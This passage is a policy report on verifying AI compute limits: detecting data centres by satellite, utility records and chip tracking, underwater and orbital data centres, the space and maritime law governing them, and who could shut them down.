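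What a government needs to know depends on the limit it is enforcing. To enforce a freeze on construction, it mainly needs to know where new sites are. To cap total deployment, it also needs to know how many chips they hold. To withdraw a model or ban a training run, it needs to know what the chips are doing, and outside evidence is weakest on that question.

### Finding a large site from above

Epoch AI compiles its database of AI data centres from news reports, company statements, permits and satellite images. Its *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's researchers once read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land,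 and recognised the buildings on it because they had already studied an Amazon site in Indiana.

The cooling equipment also indicates how much electricity a site can use, since nearly all of it turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. An estimate based on the towers' water flow, as listed in a permit, was almost the same. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of the power available for computing are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Estimating how many chips that power can run is less certain, because Epoch AI usually has to assume which chips the owner installed.

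The method sometimes goes badly wrong. It produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, to October 2023. In June 2025, coloured smears in satellite images suggested that the first building was running. Spinning fans leave these smears because satellites record different colours at slightly different moments. In March 2026 another building had its cooling towers, but no water vapour was rising from them and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch AI judged that it wasn't yet fully in use. By August three buildings were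 running, with an estimated 170 megawatts of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The images don't show whether the chips are training a model or answering questions.

Satellite images can also reveal that a company has exaggerated. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares this claim with an image taken 18 days earlier, in which parts of the foundations were still missing. The steelwork seems to have been only nearing completion in August. The report concludes that images are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site. It also concludes that they aren't well suited to finding data centres from scratch, so analysts usually need a tip about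 where to look.

Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026, that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, though the true figure could be from 30 to 79 percent. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States. It says sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

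### How many buildings would someone have to check?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how detection gets harder as sites shrink. A 10-megawatt data centre fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building that small. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. The cooling equipment at a 1-megawatt site looks like what a hospital or hotel has on its roof, and a 100-kilowatt site has nothing distinctive outside the building.

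Koopmanschap and Barten put the dividing line between detectable and undetectable sites at about 10 megawatts. They equate that to 10,000 H100-equivalents, which allows less power for supporting equipment than the estimates used earlier. The evidence for the line is thin and comes from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. In its test, the program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of these. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a more determined search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than any published so far.

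A search would also produce false leads. The United States has almost six million commercial buildings. If a program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, someone would have to check about 6,000 buildings, several times the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide.

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), which has the best-known counts of data centres, estimates that 335 to 1,325 sites worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts and that 10,000 to 30,000 have more than 0.1 megawatts. Its central estimate for sites above 100 megawatts is 140, with a range of 110 to 225. Pilz and Heim reached this estimate by adding up the sites that the large US cloud companies had reported and assuming that China had half as many. The counts probably leave out many company-owned and Chinese sites, and the true numbers are surely higher now. They also cover data centres of every kind, most of which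 had few AI chips in 2023.

The table compares three sizes of site. The land figures are scaled down from the earlier estimate for a 100-megawatt site powered only by solar panels and batteries. The fuel figures are for sites that get all their power from diesel generators and have no pipeline.

| | One server, about 10 kW | 10 MW site | 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 8 | 6,900 | 69,000 |
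| Data centres above this size (2023) | No estimate | 335 to 1,325 | 110 to 225 |
| In satellite images | Nothing to see | Usually recognisable by its cooling | Recognisable, often from the start of construction |
| In utility records | Looks like a few homes | One of many large, steady customers | One of the largest customers |
| Land for solar panels | 500 to 1,000 square metres | 0.5 to 1 square kilometre | 5 to 10 square kilometres |
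| Diesel deliveries | Less than one road tanker a year | About 2 a day | About 19 a day |

Some proposed rules would apply to sites far too small for satellites to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100 chips (two servers). Satellite images start to become reliable for finding sites at about 600 times that size.

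Sites are harder to find and assess when their operators deliberately hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could completely rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* likewise calls data centres "costly to conceal."

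### What changes when a site leaves the grid

Utility records can help investigators find data centres, which use nearly as much electricity at 3 a.m. as at noon, unlike offices, which use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also have steady demand, and the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. The records can therefore narrow the search but can't confirm that a site is running AI. Investigators also need the utility's cooperation, which a foreign government may not get. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that states will share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

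An off-grid site doesn't appear in these records. But it needs its own power plant, and a 100-megawatt plant is easier to spot than the data centre.

*Global Renewables Watch* (2025) has already used satellite images to locate commercial solar installations in every country and date their construction as far back as 2017. In France, *OpenPVMapper* (2026) used aerial photographs to map rooftop panels rated at 36 kilowatts or less. A 100-megawatt site that ran only on solar and batteries would need about 464 megawatts of panels, roughly 13,000 times the capacity of the largest of those rooftop systems. The panels wouldn't show who used the electricity, but a solar farm that large with no power line leading away must be supplying something nearby, which would justify a closer look.

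A typical gas turbine turns 35 to 40 percent of the energy in its fuel into electricity, so a site that generates 100 megawatts for itself releases 250 to 285 megawatts of heat in total, compared with 100 for a site on the grid. Much of that heat leaves through a few exhaust stacks, so thermal cameras can show which turbines are running, which ordinary photographs often can't. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that the news organisation flew a thermal drone near xAI's plant in Southaven, Mississippi, and found more than a dozen turbines without permits burning gas. Campaigners had earlier hired a plane and counted 35 turbines at the company's first Memphis data centre. Satellites can also detect exhaust gases, as the NASA satellite measurements over Southaven showed.

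Outsiders can also learn about a gas-powered site from its air permit applications. Epoch AI finds that these often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Not every government publishes the applications, and xAI started running its turbines in Southaven before it had any permits there. Still, a developer who follows the rules may disclose more about an off-grid gas site than about one that buys its power from a utility.

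Leaving the grid probably makes a 100-megawatt site easier to detect. The effect is less clear at 10 megawatts. Half a square kilometre of solar panels is easy to see, but many solar farms are that size, and a handful of turbines could belong to a factory. Neither the utility nor a satellite would pick out a single server even if it were on the grid.

### Following the chips instead

Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments track AI chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret buildings. Few companies make the chips, so governments would have few factories to monitor, and tracking works just as well when the chips go to scattered or off-grid sites.

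Existing records of who owns AI chips are good but incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million could be traced to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they would fill about fourteen 100-megawatt sites. There is no evidence that anyone has gathered them in one place, but the number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

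These are outsiders' estimates, and a government can get more accurate figures by requiring chip sellers to keep records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even classified government projects have probably bought chips through channels that investigators could trace. The main gap is that sales records show who bought the chips but not which building they are in, and the buyer can resell or move them.

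Chips could also report their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a chip answers signals from servers in different parts of the world, and the servers time its replies. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives within one millisecond of the server sending its signal, the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away, and several servers together can narrow down the area. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key so that no other device can answer in its place. The system depends on that key staying secret, and Scher and Thiergart expect chips would need better protection against tampering before governments could trust the system.

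### What are the chips doing?

An investigator who knows where a site is and how many chips it holds may still know nothing about the models it runs. Epoch AI often can't even find out who uses a data centre, because AI companies rent computing from cloud companies under private contracts. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* makes a similar point about Chinese use of American chips, and argues that the US government needs "know your customer" rules, which would make cloud companies verify their customers' identities.

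Outsiders can learn a little from a site's network traffic, whether or not the site generates its own power. During training, almost all the data that chips exchange stays inside the building, so an outside observer sees only occasional downloads of data and software, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider a weak signal at best. A site that serves customers has steadier traffic, and the network company can see how much there is and where it goes. If the traffic is encrypted, as most is, the company can't see which model produced the answers.

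Better evidence has to come from inside. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six sources that could each provide meaningful evidence of what a data centre does:

- security features in the chips that log their activity
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
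- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. The methods that rely on people could start soon, since governments have used them for other purposes. Those that rely on chips and sensors still have unsolved technical problems, and Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around these methods until researchers make substantial progress.

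Inspectors could use such evidence to check whether a site's declared work accounts for all the time its chips were running. Large sites are easier to find, but this check is harder there because a secret training run would take up a smaller share of the chips' time. Training Kimi K2.5 took the equivalent of about 5.4 million H100-hours, if the chips ran at 30 percent of their peak. A 100-megawatt site has about 600 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of them to rule out a secret run of that size. At a 10-megawatt site, they would have to account for about 91 percent.

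Confirming that nobody is running a withdrawn model would be harder still because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, monitoring a model's use requires knowing about every copy. They suggest keeping the weights inside one data centre with strong security and watching that data centre closely. This could work for a closed model, but not for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

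Whistleblowers are also more useful at big sites. Hundreds of people may work on a 100-megawatt data centre, and any of them could report what they know, while a single server might have one owner and no staff. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and don't claim that any of these methods would reveal what someone does with eight chips.

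### Data centres under the sea

Water hides a data centre from ordinary cameras, so a state might use the seabed to evade an AI treaty. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) assesses whether a state could train a frontier model underwater with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and whether others would notice. Such a cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, at least 65 times as much as the first stage of Highlander's site near Shanghai, which began operating in May 2026.

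They think power and cooling would be manageable, but the constant repairs that a large training run needs would be a severe problem because the operator would have to raise a container for each one. Only a wealthy state that cared more about secrecy than about cost or speed would have a reason to try.

Teague and colleagues find that a finished underwater site would be hard to detect. Its heat would seldom show at the surface. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers, but other marine equipment makes similar sounds, and the microphones would probably have to be inside the host country's territorial waters. Construction would be much easier to spot, because satellites can track the ships that lay submarine cables. There are only about 60 of these ships in the world, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the power cables required. Repair visits could attract attention for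 as long as the site was in use.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a state trying to hide a large cluster would more likely choose an underground site or one disguised as an ordinary industrial building. Such sites might be easier to detect once they were running, but building and maintaining them would attract less notice. That seems plausible, though the team made detailed estimates only for the underwater option and discussed the others briefly. They also studied training, for which maintenance matters most. A small underwater site for inference would suffer less from failed parts, since the remaining servers could keep working.

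Floating data centres like the ones Panthalassa plans should be easier to find than anything on the seabed. Radar satellites can already detect ships at night and through cloud.

### Satellites that everyone can see

A large satellite is almost impossible to put into orbit unnoticed. A rocket launch is visible for hundreds of kilometres, and the US military tracks objects in low orbit down to about the size of a softball and publishes most of their paths. Hobbyists with telescopes track many of the secret satellites. Companies also reveal their plans years ahead because they need radio licences. Blue Origin, for example, has applied to the FCC to launch 51,600 computing satellites, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026).

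Outsiders can also estimate the maximum amount of computing on a satellite more easily than in a building. A satellite gets all its electricity from its solar panels, which other satellites can photograph. At 20 percent efficiency, the 250 kilowatts planned for a Starmind satellite would need about 900 square metres of panels. The size of the radiators sets another limit. If inspectors counted the chips before launch, their count would remain a reliable maximum for years because nobody could easily add more, whereas a building would need repeated inspections.

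None of this reveals what a satellite computes, because one running an approved model looks the same from outside as one running a banned model. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026), which proposes a system for checking AI decisions on board small satellites, examined existing orbital computing projects, including Starcloud's, and found that none had defined a way to oversee an AI system's decisions while it runs. It warns that a satellite may operate on its own for 86 minutes of each orbit. That figure applies to satellites that can communicate only when they pass over a ground station. Starmind satellites would have laser links to the Starlink network, so their operator could probably reach them at almost any time.

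A government with access to the ground segment could therefore learn quite a lot. By the earlier estimates, one Starmind satellite answering questions would send about 3.4 megabits of text a second. The weights of Kimi K3 come to 1,400 GB at half a byte per parameter, which is more data than that satellite would send as text in a month. Uploading a new model would stand out, unless the satellite also handled images or video. But a single ground station might carry only a fraction of the traffic, mixed with that of ordinary Starlink customers. The operator's control centre would be a better place to look, because its records should show which models went to which satellites. An inspector would still need some way to check that the records had not been falsified.

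Attestation by the chips could provide that check. A chip would use its secret key to sign a statement of which software and weights it had loaded, and the satellite would send the statement to the ground. Reports on the workload would be much more valuable than reports on location, which would add little because anyone can look up where a satellite is. Workload reports might even be more trustworthy from orbit than from Earth, because nobody can take apart a chip in orbit to extract its key, while an owner on the ground has years to do so. If inspectors examined the hardware and sealed it until launch, the remaining danger would come mainly from flaws in the software or the chip's design, which Baker and colleagues consider serious and unsolved. The state that licenses the satellite would also need to require the attestation equipment before launch.

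## Whose law applies to computers in orbit, at sea and in remote places?

Some country's law applies to an AI data centre almost wherever it is. A desert site comes under the law of the state whose territory it is on, and a ship or satellite comes under the law of the state that registered it. The operator must also obey the laws of countries where it has offices or customers. However, US satellite licensing doesn't cover the AI models on board. A country can do little about a satellite it didn't license, and it has no right to inspect another state's satellite in orbit.

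New Atlas describes SpaceX's Starmind constellation as a way to sidestep "the physical and regulatory limitations of terrestrial facilities." Sharma, the AI governance advocate, goes further in JURIST, warning of "Legal Ghost Ships", orbital processors that no democratic audit or subpoena can reach. By contrast, the law firm Foley Hoag's *Navigating The Challenges Of Data Center Growth* (2026) describes satellite law as relatively mature after more than 60 years, though parts of it are untested.

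### What the space treaties require

The Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, forbids countries from claiming territory in space, so no country governs an orbit the way it governs its own land. Instead, the treaty makes countries responsible for their companies and objects in space (United Nations, 2002).

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of private companies. It also requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" of companies' activities there. The treaty doesn't define "appropriate". Sharma takes it to mean the state that launched the satellite, but the treaty uses launching only to decide who pays for damage. For Starmind, the appropriate state is the United States either way, because SpaceX is an American company and launches from there.

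Under Article VIII, the state that registers a satellite keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. The United States can therefore apply its own law on board a Starmind satellite, but it has to choose to. Congress did so for patents in 1990, when it made using an invention on a US-controlled spacecraft count as using it in the United States. Other laws are less clear. SpaceX argues in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, doesn't apply to operations solely in space. A future AI law could face the same objection unless Congress wrote it to cover satellites or the companies that run them.

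Article VII and the Liability Convention of 1972 make launching states liable for damage their space objects cause. A launching state is one that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. It must pay for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight even if no one was at fault. For damage to another state's satellite, it pays only if it or someone it is responsible for was at fault.

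The Convention limits "damage" to death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. The United States would have to pay if a Starmind satellite fell on a house in Brazil, but Brazil would probably have no claim if a model on that satellite leaked Brazilians' medical records, since the definition doesn't mention privacy.

Only states can bring these claims, so an injured company has to persuade a government to act for it. If diplomacy doesn't settle a claim within a year, either side can demand a three-member commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that. States have rarely used the process. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and settled for C$3 million.

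Nobody has much experience of proving fault in orbit. Foley Hoag describes a near miss between a European Space Agency satellite and a Starlink satellite. No protocol determined which satellite should move, and the two operators had not agreed how likely a collision had to be before either satellite moved.

The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, requires a launching state to enter each satellite in a national register. If there are several launching states, they agree which one registers it. If a Luxembourg company buys a launch from Florida, the United States is a launching state because of the launch site, and Luxembourg may be one because its company bought the launch. The two governments could agree that Luxembourg registers the satellite and so has jurisdiction over it. The registering state must tell the United Nations the satellite's general function, but not what software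 it runs.

A separate body, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), coordinates the radio frequencies that satellites use. Companies can't apply to it directly, so a state files on their behalf. The ITU can't fine an operator or switch off a satellite, and it relies on states to enforce its rules through their own licences. Its radio rules stop at 3,000 gigahertz, far below the frequencies of lasers, so they cover Starmind's backup radio but not its laser links. SpaceX says it could still command the satellites through that radio.

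### What a US licence covers

No single US agency regulates orbital data centres. A legal briefing published by Mondaq lists several that may have to approve one:

- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries and reviews what the rocket carries.
- The FCC licenses radio use and satellite operations, and approves plans for avoiding debris.
- The Office of Space Commerce, part of the Commerce Department, licenses satellites that take images of Earth.

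A project may also need export approval, a national security review or an environmental review. None of these is a licence to run a particular AI model. The FAA's payload review comes closest, because the agency can object to a payload that would endanger public safety, national security or foreign policy. But the review takes place before launch, and the operator can upload a different model afterwards.

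The FCC interprets its powers over spacecraft narrowly. In July 2026 it licensed a test satellite for Reflect Orbital, a company that wants to use mirrors in space to light up places on Earth at night. More than 1,800 people sent letters about the application, and most of the objections concerned the mirror. In its *Order and Authorization* (2026), the FCC examined the satellite's radio use and debris plan, but held that the mirror's other effects were beyond its authority. It wrote that its licensing power "does not inherently extend to all activities that a spacecraft conducts in space," and cited court rulings that it can't use a general duty to serve the public interest to regulate things Congress never put in its charge.

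The order is about a mirror, but its reasoning seems to apply to AI too. The model a satellite runs has no effect on debris and little or no effect on radio interference. If the FCC made removing a dangerous model a condition of SpaceX's licence, the company would have a good argument in court that the FCC had exceeded its powers. A satellite that communicated only by laser might not need an FCC licence, since the statute the FCC relies on covers transmission by radio. Starmind has a backup radio, so it remains under the FCC's jurisdiction.

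The Office of Space Commerce has started a voluntary pilot programme to certify new kinds of space activity, including orbital data centres. A certificate has "no direct legal effect", according to Mondaq. Congress would have to pass a law to turn the certificate into a licence.

The US doesn't require data centres on the ground or in orbit to have a licence for the models they run, so moving to orbit doesn't remove an existing check on what the chips compute.

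### Swarm's four unauthorised satellites

The FCC can punish an American company that launches satellites without its permission, even if the launch takes place in another country. Swarm Technologies, a California start-up, wanted to launch four tiny communications satellites called SpaceBees, but the FCC refused because it doubted that other operators could reliably track anything so small. In January 2018, a few weeks after the refusal, Swarm launched them anyway on an Indian government rocket, as the Los Angeles Times' *‘Move fast and break things,’ satellite edition* (2018) reported.

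The FCC had found out about the launch by March 7, when one of its officials, Anthony Serafini, wrote to Swarm (*STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside*, 2018). He said the FCC had set aside a permit it had granted Swarm after the launch, while it considered whether the launch affected the company's fitness to hold licences. The investigation also found unauthorised weather balloons and radio tests from 2017, according to In Compliance Magazine.

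Swarm settled in December, admitting that it had broken the law and agreeing to a $900,000 penalty and a five-year compliance plan, according to Quartz's *The first illegal satellite launch came with a $900,000 penalty*. It also had to send the FCC pre-launch reports for three years, according to Fortune (2018). The FCC's commissioners had rejected a smaller penalty that their staff negotiated. O'Rielly (2018) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly* that even the larger penalty was probably too small to deter others, though he thought the bad publicity might. Ten months after the settlement, the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion, Order and Authorization* (2019) allowed Swarm to deploy and operate its constellation. SpaceX bought the company in 2021.

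Launching from India didn't protect Swarm from the FCC, because its staff and money were in California and it needed the agency's approval for everything it planned next. The suspended permit may have worried the company more than the fine did. SpaceX is even more exposed to such pressure, since Starlink also depends on FCC licences.

But the FCC didn't prevent the launch, and took 11 months to settle with a company that cooperated. A government trying to withdraw a dangerous model couldn't wait that long. An operator that already had its satellites in orbit and wanted nothing more from the regulator would also have less reason to settle.

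### Territorial waters, the high seas and remote land

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States hasn't ratified but mostly follows, bases jurisdiction on distance from the coast. Within 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres), the coastal state's law applies much as it does on land, although foreign ships may pass through. Microsoft's underwater test off Orkney and Highlander's modules off Hainan were both close to shore, so each was subject to its host country's law.

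A coastal state has narrower rights in its exclusive economic zone, which extends to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres). These include the sole right to produce energy from water and wind, and to authorise and regulate structures built for economic purposes. A data centre on a platform 100 kilometres offshore would need the state's permission. Panthalassa's floating data centres, which would run on wave power, would probably need it too.

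The high seas lie beyond these zones, and normally only the state whose flag a ship flies has jurisdiction over it there. A warship may board a foreign ship on the high seas if it suspects piracy, slave trading or one of a few other offences, which don't include running a banned AI model. It may also board a ship that has no nationality. The Convention doesn't define "ship", so it isn't clear whether a drifting float full of chips is one. A float with no flag would have much less protection, so its owner would have good reason to register it somewhere.

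Shipowners can choose which country's flag their ships fly. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register large fleets that belong mostly to foreigners. Shipowners call their flags "flags of convenience" because they bring lower taxes or lighter rules. The Convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but the requirement has little force. In a 1999 case about the tanker *Saiga*, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other states can't refuse to recognise a ship's registration on the ground that it lacks this link.

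Some countries are lax in regulating ships that fly their flags, and other states partly make up for this by inspecting foreign ships that enter their ports. A float carrying computers might avoid these inspections by staying at sea for years, although the vessels that repaired it would still have to use a port.

Unlike the high seas, almost all land is part of some country's territory, so a data centre in a desert or beside a remote mine is subject to all of that country's laws. Distance may make the authorities slower to notice it, but a sympathetic government would help a developer seeking lenient treatment more than a remote site would. xAI's turbines, for example, ran for more than a year in a suburb of Memphis because the state accepted them.

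| Location | Whose law governs the hardware | Who may inspect it without the operator's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Remote land | The state it is in | That state |
| Up to 12 nautical miles from shore | The coastal state | The coastal state |
| A platform 12 to 200 nautical miles out | Mainly the coastal state | The coastal state |
| A ship on the high seas | The flag state | The flag state, and others only in a few cases |
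| Orbit | The state of registry | The state of registry, in practice only before launch |

### Laws that apply wherever the computer is

Many laws depend on who runs or uses a system, so moving the hardware doesn't avoid them. The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers providers and business users outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. The Act therefore applies when someone in Lyon gets an answer from a model running on a satellite over the Pacific.

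The Act also lets the European Commission tell the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But this removes the model only from the EU market, so the same satellites could keep running it for customers in Asia. The Act exempts systems that serve only military or national security purposes.

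Data protection law works in a similar way. According to Mondaq, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies established in the Union "regardless of whether the processing takes place in the Union or not". It also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. In the United States, the CLOUD Act requires communications and cloud companies to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" when a court orders it, even if the data is abroad. A US court could therefore require SpaceX to produce a customer's files stored in orbit. Foley Hoag expects orbital computing to complicate existing conflicts between such laws, for example when the CLOUD Act requires a disclosure that the GDPR restricts.

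Export controls restrict who can obtain advanced AI chips, but US rules don't treat launching an item into space as an export. Shipping chips to another country for launch is an export, and so is transferring control of a satellite to someone in China. Renting out computing time has generally not counted as one. The controls could therefore stop a Chinese company from buying an American computing satellite but might not stop it from renting time on one, as is also the case with data centres on the ground.

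Governments can enforce these laws against SpaceX because it sells Starlink service across Europe. They would have much less power over a company with no staff, property or customers in their country.

### Where the law runs out

Foley Hoag's account of the law in general is better than Sharma's, because a US court could order SpaceX to hand over data from orbit. But its article concentrates on service failures, collisions and data protection. It doesn't consider the case where the gaps matter most, in which a government wants a particular model switched off.

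One danger is that operators will shop for lenient regulators, which Muhammad Rabeet Ali of the University of London calls "orbital regulatory arbitrage". In the abstract of his paper, given in Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres* (2026), he warns that the choice of registry could determine which law governs the world's data, wherever the users live. Some operators already shop around. In 2021 Rwanda filed with the ITU for more than 300,000 satellites that the start-up E-Space was planning, and SpaceX refers to operators that "choose to license overseas."

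Ali proposes that a state should need a genuine link to a satellite before registering it, but a similar rule for ships has coexisted with flags of convenience for decades. Space law has one safeguard that maritime law lacks, because only a launching state can register a satellite. However, a state that "procures" a launch counts as a launching state, and states disagree about whether a government does so when one of its companies buys a launch. A company might therefore be able to register its satellite in a lenient country just by setting up a subsidiary there to buy the launch.

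Rockets are a stronger constraint for now. Any constellation launched on Starship from Texas or Florida would make the United States a launching state, liable for any damage the satellites caused. That gives the US government a reason to look closely at who owns them, which it can do through the FAA's payload review. The constraint would weaken if a country with lax rules acquired its own cheap heavy rocket.

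Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty doesn't close the gap in US licensing. It requires states to make sure that their companies' activities conform to the treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but was written before anyone planned to run AI there. A government could meet this duty without ever asking which models a constellation ran.

A state that didn't license the satellite has few remedies under the treaties. It can ask for consultations under Article IX, but only about activities that might interfere with other uses of space, and the licensing state doesn't have to change anything as a result. The Liability Convention is little help unless the satellite has caused physical damage. The state can still act on its own territory, for example by refusing permission for ground stations. The FCC accepts this in its licence for Reflect Orbital, under which radio contact with stations in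 countries such as Norway and Iceland is subject to local law.

The clearest gap in the law is inspection in orbit. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 lets its leading members send observers into any station on the continent at any time. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets states visit each other's stations and equipment, with advance notice and on a reciprocal basis, but only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. A government therefore has no right to visit a rival's data centre in Earth orbit.

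## Who could stop a self-powered site or a satellite, and how?

The company that runs a data centre can usually shut it down within minutes or hours, whether the data centre is in a desert, at sea or in orbit. The company's home government can order a shutdown and, if the company refuses, send police to a site on land. Other governments have far less control over a satellite, although they can restrict who uses it. Destroying a large constellation would probably cost more than launching it did, and the debris would endanger the attacker's own satellites.

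The table compares four actors. The home state is the state where the site is located, whose flag the vessel flies, or that licenses the satellite. The last row, for a state with no space programme, covers only data centres elsewhere, because that state is the home state of any data centre on its own land. The times are rough estimates and assume that the actor has already decided to act and prepared to do so.

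| Actor | Off-grid site on land | Site at sea | Satellite constellation | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Shutdown command: minutes | Shutdown command: minutes to hours | Shutdown command: minutes to hours | Customers lose the service |
| Home state | Order to the company, fuel cut-off or police: hours to days | Order to the company: hours to days; seizure: days to weeks | Order to the company, or taking over its control centre: hours to weeks; launch ban: years | The state may lose services it relies on |
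| Rival great power | Cyberattack or strike: minutes to days; chip embargo: years | Cyberattack, seizure or sinking: hours to weeks | Jamming: hours, but only locally; attack on ground stations: days; destroying the satellites: probably impractical | Retaliation or war, and long-lasting debris in orbit |
| State with no space programme | Blocking the service at home: days to months | The same | The same, but with more gaps | Its own users lose the service |

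### What an operator can switch off

An operator can stop a single model by ending the program that runs it and deleting its weights, while everything else at the site keeps working. Few others could target one model so precisely from a distance. SpaceX could send a Starmind satellite the commands to stop a model through its Starlink network.

SpaceX has already cut off Starlink internet service in several places. The most disputed case was during the war in Ukraine. *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a Reuters investigation reprinted in the Daily Asian Age, reports that Elon Musk told a senior engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukrainian troops were trying to retake. Three people familiar with the order said staff complied and deactivated at least a hundred terminals, the dishes that customers use. Drones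 lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed, although Ukraine later recaptured the town.

The sources thought Musk feared that a Ukrainian advance would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons. SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without saying what was wrong with it. Zadorozhnyy points out in *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* that Musk had written a few months earlier that "Starlink will never turn off its terminals". If Reuters is right, one instruction to one engineer was enough to cut off Starlink along part of a front line. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon for an explanation but got little.

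On February 5, 2026, SpaceX cut off Russian troops instead, at Ukraine's request. Ukraine drew up a list of approved terminals and SpaceX disabled the others in the country, according to Kolomychenko (2026) in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*. SpaceX also shuts down any terminal there that moves faster than 90 kilometres an hour, so that Russia can't use one to guide an attack drone. By February 9 Russian forces were bringing large numbers of their own terminals to the front, according to an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister cited by the Warsaw think tank OSW (2026). Kolomychenko expected the loss to slow Russian units but not to collapse their command system, since they still had radios and fibre-optic cables.

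The third case concerns compounds in Myanmar, near the Thai border, where gangs run online scams. Thailand cut off electricity and internet to some of the compounds in February 2025, but Starlink reportedly filled the gap. A Thai politician publicly appealed to Musk that month. In October SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink kits near suspected scam centres, according to The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* (2025). But the Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* cites reports of Starlink units still working in two compounds, and says the US Justice Department issued seizure warrants for terminals in November.

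SpaceX can therefore turn Starlink off by area, by individual device or by speed. Stopping a computer on its own satellite should be at least as easy for the company as stopping a dish in someone else's hands. But it was slow to act in Myanmar, where the Thai politician appealed more than eight months before the announcement, and in Ukraine it seems to have acted in 2022 without any government asking. So an operator's ability to stop a system is useful to a government only if the operator agrees with that government or has to obey it.

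An operator can also lose control of its own system. In 2022 hackers disabled thousands of modems across Europe by attacking the ground segment of Viasat, another satellite internet company. Forethought considers the ground segment the weakest part of an orbital data centre's security. Whoever took over the control centre could stop the satellites or keep them running against the owner's wishes.

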